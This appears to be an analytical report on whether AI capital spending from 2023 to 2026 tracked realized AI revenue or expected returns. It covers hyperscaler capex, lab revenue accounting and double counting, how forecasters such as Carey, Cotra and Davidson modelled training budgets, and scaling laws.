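# Expected returns versus realized revenue as the driver of AI investment, 2023 to 2026

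## What counts as AI spending and AI revenue

Between 2023 and 2026, a handful of technology companies spent far more on AI chips and data centres than AI products earned. Most of the money passed through hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (which owns Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), and Oracle is often counted as a fifth. Some of their largest customers are frontier labs such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), which develop the most capable AI models.

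In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together had $207 billion of capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. That was up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* reporting relayed by Finance.ua. In the same quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The gap between capex and revenue needs an explanation, but dividing one sum by the other would mislead, because the capex also serves customers unconnected to either lab and will keep serving them for years.

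Companies may have spent on AI because it was already bringing in revenue, because other businesses such as search advertising and online retail gave them profits to spend, or because they expected AI to pay off later. The reason matters to forecasters as well as investors. Some models that try to predict when transformative AI (AI with an effect on the economy comparable to the industrial revolution) will arrive need an assumption about how much a developer will pay for its largest training run in a given year. If spending follows past revenue, a modeller can cap that budget at some share of what AI has already earned. If spending follows expectations, that cap will limit it too early and the forecast date will be too late.

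### The source of the money and the reason for spending it

Alphabet can fund a data centre from search advertising profits and still build it because its managers expect AI to make money later. The search profits explain how Alphabet could afford the data centre, but not why it chose to build one instead of paying a dividend.

AI spending and revenue are hard to separate from the rest of Meta's business, which is funded by advertising. When Meta issued its first capex forecast for 2026, $115–135 billion, it attributed the increase to both its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its core business. Newsday quoted the analyst Debra Aho Williamson in 2025 as saying that "advertising is the foundation; AI is the growth engine." She thought 26% revenue growth showed that AI inside Meta's advertising products was already working. If she is right, some of Meta's advertising revenue is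 also AI revenue. But TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Meta, ricavi in crescita e cassa negativa* argues that advertising prices and volumes can rise for many reasons, and that crediting one technology would take a causal measurement that company totals do not allow.

Amazon has the same problem. In S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026), analysts pointed to returns inside the hyperscalers' own operations that may never appear in their cloud results. One example came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy: shoppers who use the company's AI assistant, Rufus, are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. (That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who ask an assistant about a product may already intend to buy it.)

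Revenue already earned can also support investment in two ways, as cash to spend and as evidence of future sales. Sales of $10 billion will not pay for $100 billion of data centres, but a board or a lender may take them as evidence that much larger sales are on the way. A company that builds for that reason is acting on an expectation based on its revenue. Expectations can also bring in cash, when investors buy shares or lend against profits they foresee.

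Company statements rarely separate AI from other spending, or current demand from expected returns. When Amazon (2026) announced in February that it would invest about $200 billion that year, it cited strong demand for its existing products and services, opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites, and a good long-term return on the capital. The announcement fits all three candidate explanations, so telling them apart will take evidence about timing and financing.

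### A training run, a compute bill and a hyperscaler's capex

Discussions of "AI spending" slide between quantities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

The smallest measure of AI spending is the cost of one training run, the weeks or months in which a developer fits a model's parameters to data on a large cluster of chips. Many timeline models use a developer's training budget, the cost of its largest run.

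A lab's total compute bill is bigger because it also covers smaller experiments, abandoned runs and inference, which is running finished models for customers. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure and computing in 2025 and nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which relayed reporting from *The Wall Street Journal*. The total bill can double without any change in the training budget if more people use the product.

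A hyperscaler's capex buys equipment that many tenants will share for years, so the cost of a data centre can be far higher than the cost of a single training run. S&P Global put the capital cost of a data centre at $25–30 billion per gigawatt of power, and described one gigawatt as a baseline for training the next generation of models. If a one-gigawatt centre lasts five years and a training run fills it for three months, the run uses a twentieth of the centre's life, or $1.25–1.5 billion of its capital cost, before electricity and staff. Counting the full cost of the centre as the capital cost of the run would therefore overstate it roughly twentyfold. This calculation is only an illustration, because chips and buildings wear out at different speeds and the S&P estimate was for a centre that does inference.

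Adding the quantities together is also a mistake, because much of a lab's compute bill is rent on machines already counted in a cloud company's capex. Compute commitments should be listed separately from both, since they are contracts for capacity in future years. Asianet Newsable put Anthropic's noncancelable cloud agreements at roughly $450 billion over seven to ten years. That is about sixty times what the company spent on compute in 2025, and most of it will not become revenue for a long time.

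Not all capex is for AI. Amazon's forecast for 2026, which it raised to $220 billion in July, also covers robots, semiconductors and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon attributes most of the *increase* in its spending to AI but gives no exact split.

### Cash spent now, costs booked later

When Amazon pays for a server, the cash leaves at once, but its accountants spread the cost over the years the server is in use. Each year's share is depreciation. During a building boom, cash spending far exceeds depreciation. Amazon bought $131.8 billion of property and equipment in 2025, while its depreciation and amortization charge, which also covers video content and leased assets, was $65.8 billion.

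A company can look very profitable while spending more cash than it takes in. In October 2026 Amazon (2026) announced its highest operating margin ever, 13.9%, together with negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) of $42.4 billion over the previous twelve months. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) explains that negative free cash flow is not an accounting loss. The capex reaches the profit and loss account later, as depreciation in 2027 and after.

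Depreciation is the right measure for checking whether this year's AI sales cover this year's wear on the equipment. Capex is better for explaining what drove the spending, because it comes closer to the time of the decision. It is still inexact, because companies can receive equipment before they pay for it. The value of equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for grew by $10.2 billion during 2025.

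Companies treat leases differently, which complicates comparisons of their capex. Amazon excludes leases from its capex. In 2025, it acquired another $2.9 billion of property and equipment under finance leases, which resemble buying on credit, and $19.9 billion of assets under operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases in its capex figure. For the twelve months to September 2023, Amazon reported free cash flow of $21.4 billion by its standard definition, but $15.9 billion after subtracting principal repayments on finance leases and similar obligations.

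### Recognized revenue and run rate

Recognized revenue is what a company has earned in a past period under accounting rules. A run rate is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. For example, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sold $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four times that is the $184 billion run rate in the headline of Amazon's announcement, which is more than AWS sold in the preceding year.

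Anthropic calculates annualized revenue by adding 13 times its last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and 12 times its monthly subscription income. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported this method, citing an unnamed source, and Willison (2026) reproduced the description.

Run rate, the last month's revenue times twelve, is close to the past year's revenue for a slow-growing company but well above it for a fast-growing AI lab. If revenue grows by a steady 10% a month, the run rate is 1.6 times the past year's revenue, and at 20% a month it is 2.25 times. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Its recognized revenue for that year was $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Comparing the run rate with 2025 capex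 would therefore overstate the company's revenue for that year by about a factor of two.

A run rate is also based on the assumption that the last month will repeat, while recognized revenue is not. An investor who pays for data centres on the basis of a run rate is therefore relying partly on expected revenue rather than earned revenue. The two measures can also give different impressions of growth over the same months. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July 2026 to $80 billion at the end of October, yet the growth of its recognized revenue slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

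### The same dollar counted more than once

Suppose a company pays $100 to use Claude through AWS. Amazon keeps $20, and Anthropic spends $40 of the remainder on renting Amazon's servers. Anthropic books $100 of revenue. Amazon books the $40 of server rental and may also book the $20, depending on its accounting. Together, the two companies report $140 to $160 of AI revenue from a customer who paid $100.

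Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay through cloud partners as revenue and lists the partners' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI counts only its own share on some of these channels, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion in third-quarter revenue are therefore not directly comparable, and some of Anthropic's lead may come from this accounting difference.

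The problem is worse further up the supply chain. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips is largely the hyperscalers' capital spending, so citing it as proof that AI earns enough to justify its cost would be circular.

Changes in the value of investments can also be mistaken for AI revenue or spending. Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because its stakes in Anthropic had risen in value, but this gain was not AI revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Financial Express traced $72.4 billion of that loss to a non-cash charge, rather than money spent on AI, on convertible notes and similar instruments that had also gained value.

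*Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026), published on a personal website, is the most detailed attempt to remove double counting from AI revenue. Published estimates of the AI market in 2025 ranged from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The $37 billion estimate, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, covers what American businesses knowingly bought as generative AI, while the research firm Gartner's $1.478 trillion includes the full retail price of any phone or computer with an AI feature. Dubach graded the evidence for AI revenue at 68 vendors and kept only segment figures from regulatory filings and dollar amounts that executives had stated on earnings calls. He then subtracted the double counting he could identify. As of May 2026, this left $63.2 billion, or about $72.5 billion on a broader definition that adds server makers' margins and some revenue from CoreWeave, a company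 that rents out AI servers.

Microsoft contributes the most to the narrow figure. Dubach subtracted $11 billion from its $37 billion of AI revenue to remove sales that overlap with OpenAI's. AWS contributes $15 billion, and Palantir, IBM, Baidu and Alibaba together contribute another $19 billion.

The range of $63 billion to $73 billion is useful as a floor, but it has serious limits:

- It leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's own revenue claims, then $25 billion and $19 billion a year, because neither company had published accounts. Anthropic has since filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share listing, so half of that reason has lapsed.
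- Google Cloud, Meta and Oracle gave no dollar figure for AI and so count for almost nothing. Dubach thinks that fuller disclosure by these and a few other companies could lift the floor to $90–100 billion with no change in the underlying business.
- The deduction for Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google, $7 billion, is his own assumption.
- Several inputs are annualized, so this is not strictly a year's recognized revenue. The parts also fail to add up exactly: the server makers' margin, which he puts at about $10.75 billion, would by itself carry the narrow figure past the broad one.

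In Dubach's comparison, AI revenue falls far short of capex under every definition he tries, but the size of the gap varies. The narrow revenue figure covers 9.2% of the roughly $690 billion in capex planned for 2026 by the four hyperscalers and Oracle. It covers between 12.6% and 15.8% of the $400–500 billion of that capex that he guesses is specific to AI. A looser revenue total of $150 billion covers 21.7% of the full capex.

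### Capex and lab revenue by year

The table compares hyperscaler capex with the revenue of the two labs, in billions of dollars. "Reported" figures were published by the company, "guided" figures are the company's own forecasts, and "leaked" figures reached the press from people with access to private accounts. "Derived" figures are calculated from other figures by simple arithmetic. A dash means the figure is missing, not zero.

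| Year | Amazon capex | Microsoft and Alphabet capex, together | Meta capex | OpenAI revenue | Anthropic revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50.3, year to September (derived) | – | – | – | 0.04 (reported) |
| 2024 | 83.0 (reported) | – | – | – | 0.39 (reported) |
| 2025 | 131.8 (reported) | about 175–180 (derived) | 70–72 (guided) | about 3.8, third quarter only (leaked) | 4.6 (reported) |
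| 2026 | 220 (guided) | about 375–385 (derived) | 135–145 (guided) | about 16.7, April to September (leaked) | 33.2, January to September (reported) |

Amazon's figures exclude leases. The 2023 figure is operating cash flow minus free cash flow, so it is net of proceeds from equipment sales and incentives. On the same net basis, Amazon spent $65.0 billion in the twelve months to September 2024, $115.9 billion in the twelve months to September 2025 and $210.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Small differences between sources often result from choices such as whether to report gross or net spending. For example, D'Innocenzio gives a net figure of $128 billion for 2025, while the table gives the gross figure of $131.8 billion.

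Meta's 2026 forecast, as given in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026), includes principal payments on finance leases. The 2025 range is the forecast Newsday reported late that year.

The Microsoft and Alphabet column is the least certain. Its 2025 figure comes from S&P Global's projection that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would spend $495 billion in 2026, 61% more than the year before. Subtracting Amazon's spending from the implied 2025 total gives the figure for the other two. The 2026 figure is what remains of Finance.ua's total of roughly $740 billion for all four companies after subtracting the other two companies' spending, and it may mix different treatments of leases. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). It is unclear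 whether that forecast covers the calendar year or Microsoft's financial year, which starts in July.

OpenAI's numbers all come from leaks. The latest originated in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which cited one person familiar with figures the company had shared with investors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) also reports revenue of about $6.7 billion for the second quarter and says third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times what it was a year earlier. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus and include its cloud partners' share of sales.

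Although four companies are a small sample, including more would change little. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that the surge in technology capex occurred at fewer than six of them, over only two years. Across the sample, companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not invest noticeably more than the rest.

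## 2018 to mid-2023: how forecasters set the budget for the largest training run

The compute that a developer can put into a training run is the money it will spend multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Forecasters count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic:

affordable FLOP = training budget in dollars × FLOP per dollar

A forecaster who thinks transformative AI needs a certain amount of compute has to predict budgets as well as chip prices. Suppose the necessary training run would cost $1 trillion today, and the largest training budget is $1 billion. If budgets stay flat and the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, the run becomes affordable in about 25 years. If budgets also double every two years, it becomes affordable in about 11.

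Between 2018 and mid-2023, forecasters tried several ways of choosing that spending path. None of the main ones started from what AI was earning.

### A trend too expensive to last

In 2018, OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis of the growth of the largest training runs. Compute for top models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, according to a later report of the same name from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

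Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could afford to keep increasing the compute in the largest training run tenfold about once a year. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly, by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. Carey estimated that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

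He started with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, and estimated that it cost roughly $10 million, including the experiments leading up to the final run. The final run alone probably cost DeepMind about $3 million at internal prices. He then set two ceilings on spending. For a company, he used a year's research and development budget, about $20 billion at Amazon or Google. For the American government, he used $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project reached at its peak.

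On these numbers, a company would hit its ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialized chips that made compute another thousand times cheaper would buy three or four more years, so Carey gave the trend between 3.5 and 10 years in all. (His footnotes contain a small slip: he calculated that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, then used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting it brings the ceilings forward by a few months and leaves the argument intact.)

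Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years. Carey called this bold, because by the end of that period no private organization could keep up with the trend, and even the government could do so for only about another year.

Carey's ceiling on company spending depends on profits from other businesses, and he did not ask what AI itself would bring in. He also treated his dates as upper bounds, since the trend could stop sooner if AI proved less useful than people expected. He thought the trend could continue much beyond a decade only if economic output grew at least tenfold a year. The most plausible cause of such growth would be AI so productive that it also justified the spending.

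AI Impacts, the forecasting project that hosted Carey's article, published another reply to OpenAI that cited the financial limits he had described. The reply warned against reading OpenAI's data as a sign that far more capable systems were close. It gave the example of drug development, where research spending had grown exponentially while progress stayed steady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later judged OpenAI's growth estimate too aggressive and noted evidence that the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the estimate.

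### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, wrote the most influential forecast of this kind, the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She estimated how much compute would be needed to train a "transformative model" with 2020 methods, and when a developer could afford it. A transformative model is one whose copies would together amount to transformative AI.

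Her median estimates of the compute needed ranged from about 10²⁸ FLOP, if training a model resembled one human growing up, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, if it resembled the whole of evolution since the first neurons. She estimated in 2022 that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would provide about 40% of the lower figure. Closing the gap would take cheaper computation, better algorithms and larger budgets.

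Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra's reasoning. Cotra thought developers would probably complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Reaching $1 billion would require spending to double about every six months, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and with what companies like Google could afford.

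She did not think AI revenue had to pay for this. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she wrote that there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to fund runs of a few hundred million dollars, even if they got only promising research results or "very modest value-added for now" in return. Capping the training budget at a share of AI revenue would have excluded those runs.

### What a company would pay for a transformative model

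For the years after 2025, Cotra instead asked how much a company would spend if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and saw a chance of training a transformative model, a prospect she called "an enormous incentive".

Cotra began with the cash that companies already had. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. A few executives could commit tens of billions of it fairly quickly if the project looked lucrative enough. The stock market valued such companies at about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra guessed that a company could borrow between 10% and 50% of its market value for such a project, which would add $100–500 billion. She also expected that if AI kept improving, these companies would become a larger part of the economy and could therefore raise money more easily.

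From this Cotra concluded that by about 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model. The whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the compute for the final run. That left about $100 billion for the final run, five times Carey's ceiling for a company. Her figure is higher mostly because Carey counted only a year's research budget, while she also counted savings and debt.

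In this argument, a company's existing wealth limits how much it can spend, but it spends because of the model's expected value. Revenue from AI matters only indirectly, as one way the companies might grow.

Cotra used the spending path to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable, but she derived that path by assuming companies could already see such a system as a realistic prize. If AI progress disappointed them, they would have less reason to spend, so the path would overestimate spending in just the cases where transformative AI is far away.

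Cotra also assumed that no single run would cost more than about 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she expected to grow by 3% a year. Her precedents were the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, or about 0.3% a year, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% of one year's GDP over its four peak years, or about 0.9% a year. A single run at her limit would therefore be very large by either standard.

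### Two years or two and a half

Cotra's forecast has the budget doubling about every two years after 2025, according to both her text and Epoch AI's summary. Hadshar instead lists a doubling time of 2.5 years as the input to her model, and adds that Cotra reviewed the post and agreed that it made sense to apply that number from 2025 onwards.

Her endpoints, $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, imply 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.26 years. Two years is the best figure for comparing her forecast with later spending, because she derived and stated it herself. The table shows the cost of the largest run, in billions of dollars, for a doubling time of two years and for a slower variant of 2.5 years.

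| Year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.26 years | Doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2030 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 2035 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| 2040 | 181 | 100 | 64 |

The choice makes little difference up to 2030, but by 2040 the rounded two-year figure gives almost twice the $100 billion that Cotra arrived at. Her ceiling doesn't affect these numbers, because the two-year path would not reach it until about 2042, assuming that 1% of American GDP was $200 billion in 2018, as Carey put it, and grew 3% a year.

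In 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward from 2050 to 2040. She also became slightly less confident that there would be a billion-dollar training run by 2025, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. She did not mention weak AI sales as a reason.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament included a question about how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

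About 30 superforecasters answered, and their median forecast for the cost of the largest run in 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years from their medians for 2024 and 2050. This is growth of less than 9% a year, compared with 41% on Cotra's path, where spending doubled every two years. At the superforecasters' rate, the largest run would cost about $57 million in 2030, $87 million in 2035 and $300 million in 2050.

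The participants worked in teams, and each team summarized its arguments in writing. Those who gave low forecasts mostly multiplied the cost of recent projects by a modest factor. One team thought that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another noted that a training run on OpenAI's old trend would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million.

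Forecasters had other reasons to expect slow growth:

- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over.
- Cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models could offset the cost of larger models.
- Language models were running short of text to train on. DeepMind's recent work on its Chinchilla model also suggested that researchers had overestimated the value of adding parameters.
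- Developers seemed to agree that a run should not last more than a few months, which limits how much one run can cost.
- AI systems might become modular, so that total spending rose while each experiment stayed small.

Teams that argued for higher spending pointed to competition between rich companies and the possibility of a national or international megaproject. Some discussed AI's predicted earnings. One team thought developers would spend more as AI created new value. Some forecasters on another team expected little profit from larger runs and suspected that researchers had been showing off.

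Several of the arguments for caution were reasonable, but they support a forecast of slower growth better than one of near-stagnation until 2050. The argument from cheaper computation is especially weak, because developers can use lower prices to train larger models instead of saving money, and since 2012 they had mostly done so.

The teams may also have overlooked secret runs. Cotra thought that the largest unreleased or proprietary model probably used 2 to 8 times as much compute as the largest published one. Multiplying $35 million by that range gives $70–280 million, still well below $1 billion but close to her conservative forecast of $300 million. (An Epoch AI estimate of the costliest run to date had already passed the tournament's median for 2024 by the time Hadshar's post appeared.)

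Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress into Cotra's model. The probability that someone could afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Of the inputs the tournament covered, the doubling time of spending made the biggest difference. But the superforecasters probably would not have accepted the rest of the model. When asked directly, they put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs.

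Projecting past costs forward could also produce high numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from $380 million in 2025, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, and projected tenfold growth every five years. That works out at about $3.8 billion in 2030 and $38 billion in 2035. The projected cost passes $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062 for that date.

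By 2035 this extrapolation is close to the $32 billion on Cotra's path, although it assumes nothing about why companies spend. If the largest run in 2035 cost about $35 billion, that alone would not show whether companies had continued a trend or responded to the prospect of a transformative model.

### Davidson's model: investment responds to AI's value

Cotra used expected value to justify her spending curve, but the curve depends only on the year. If AI became surprisingly useful in 2027, the budget for 2028 would stay the same unless she revised it. Economists would call her spending path exogenous, because the modeller fixes it in advance.

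Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, made spending respond to events within his 2023 model. Investment grows at one pace until people notice how much economic value AI could create, and faster afterwards. His summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, describes the model as a more detailed version of Cotra's. In her model, algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates regardless of what AI can do at the time.

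Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the total amount people earned doing it in 2020. Partial automation speeds up research and raises GDP. Once people recognize its value, they invest more, developers can afford larger training runs, and the resulting models can automate more tasks. A surge of investment partway through would shorten the time between 20% and full automation.

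People can notice AI's value before it has earned much. Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations that made it a priority could adapt the work to AI within a year, and doing so would be profitable. An AI system can meet that definition before any company has changed how it works or paid for the result. He also warns that economic statistics lag behind capabilities. Investors can learn what AI is worth from high sales, but a convincing demonstration might also be enough.

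The drawback of this approach is that the modeller has to decide when people notice, and that choice can change the projected budget several-fold. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025 and the budget doubles every two years until people notice, then every year after that. (These rates are invented for illustration, not taken from Davidson.) If people notice in 2030, the largest run in 2035 costs $181 billion. If they notice in 2033, it costs $64 billion, and if they never do, it costs $32 billion.

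### Trend, revenue or anticipated value

The table sorts the forecasts by what determines the budget.

| Forecast | How the largest budget grows | Ceiling | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Tenfold every 1.1–1.4 years from $10 million | $20 billion for a company, $200 billion for the US government | Past trend, up to a limit set by existing wealth |
| Cotra, to 2025 | Doubles about every six months, to $1 billion | – | Past trend and excitement about deep learning |
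| Cotra, after 2025 | Doubles about every two years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Anticipated value, within what companies could raise |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Doubles every 8.4 years from $35 million | – | Recent costs with a modest multiplier |
| Epoch AI's extrapolation | Tenfold every five years from $380 million | – | Past trend |
| Davidson, 2023 | Faster once people notice AI's economic value | – | Anticipated value |

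None of these rules sets the budget as a share of revenue that AI has already earned. Carey and Cotra used company accounts, but the research budgets and cash they counted came overwhelmingly from businesses other than AI. Davidson's rule comes closest to using AI revenue, because AI sales could persuade people to invest, but the rule does not require any sales.

The extrapolations do not explain why spending grew. Revenue, other profits or hope of future returns may have driven the past trend in training costs, and projecting that trend forward assumes that whatever drove it will continue at the same strength. Epoch AI recognized this gap, and its recommendations for future work included studying trends in investment, AI revenue and how developers divide their spending.

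## 2019 to early 2025: how scaling laws and the prospect of AGI became a case for investors

In Davidson's model, investment speeds up once people notice how much value AI could create. Frontier labs had been trying to make investors notice since 2019, at first with almost nothing to sell. They said they might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that larger training runs would bring it closer in a predictable way. The evidence for predictability came from scaling laws. These formulas, fitted to experiments, relate a model's prediction error to its training compute, data and number of parameters.

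### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how bad its predictions are. The less probability the model gave to the token that came next, the higher the loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell along smooth curves as models grew, with some trends holding over a ten-million-fold range. For a developer limited only by compute, their formula is:

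L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, so loss falls by 11%.

That curve has to flatten somewhere, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and separated the effects of model size and data:

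L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model. After training more than 400 models, DeepMind's researchers concluded that a developer with more compute should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times larger that took the same compute to train.

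Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in how Hoffmann's team had fitted the constants and estimated them again. With the new constants, Chinchilla's loss is:

1.817 (floor) + 0.082 (limited size) + 0.075 (limited data) = 1.974

Ten times the compute pays for about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as much data:

1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921

Ten times the compute lowers loss by 2.7%, or 3.5% with the original constants, and raises the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. These gains are small, although the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a third.

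The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training setup and curve fitting can significantly change the conclusions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as an empirical model that may change outside the range where researchers fitted it.

### Predicting GPT-4

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to predict the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained smaller models by the same methods, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted their losses to a curve that levels off at a minimum. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was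 very accurate.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. It left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most predictions were close, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as earlier models got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

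Outsiders could not repeat the forecast because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. The result still mattered to anyone paying for a large training run because it reduced the risk of spending heavily on a model that trained badly, though OpenAI published no similar forecast of sales.

### From lower loss to profit

The scaling law predicts only how a model's loss falls as compute increases. For an investor in a lab to earn a return, the lower loss also has to make the model more useful, customers have to pay for the improvement, and the profit has to go to that lab instead of a rival.

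There was good evidence that models became more useful as their loss fell, but the gains were uneven. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, both models scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles. (Compute was also not the only difference between the two models.)

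Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) offer a simple account in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* of how a small drop in loss can produce a large jump in test scores. Suppose a model has to get T tokens right in a row to answer a question, and its chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. Its chance of answering correctly is then about e^(−LT), where L is the part of the loss above the floor. In the Chinchilla example, L falls from 0.157 to 0.104, which would raise the success rate on a ten-token answer from 21% to 35%.

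Once a model is nearly always right, further improvement takes much more compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate from the original Chinchilla results that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, or about 49 times with the corrected exponents. How much a customer would pay for that improvement depends on the work. They compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so she gains little once the agent is close to 100% accurate. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can manage, so she keeps benefiting from better models.

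There was much less evidence that greater capability would bring in revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2024, but only to $0.39 billion, and a few years of growth from almost nothing are weak evidence about a market of hundreds of billions of dollars. Prices were also falling fast. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. A lab that kept selling the same capability would therefore need about ten times the usage each year to keep its revenue steady. Altman expected lower prices to lead to much more use, but he did not estimate how much.

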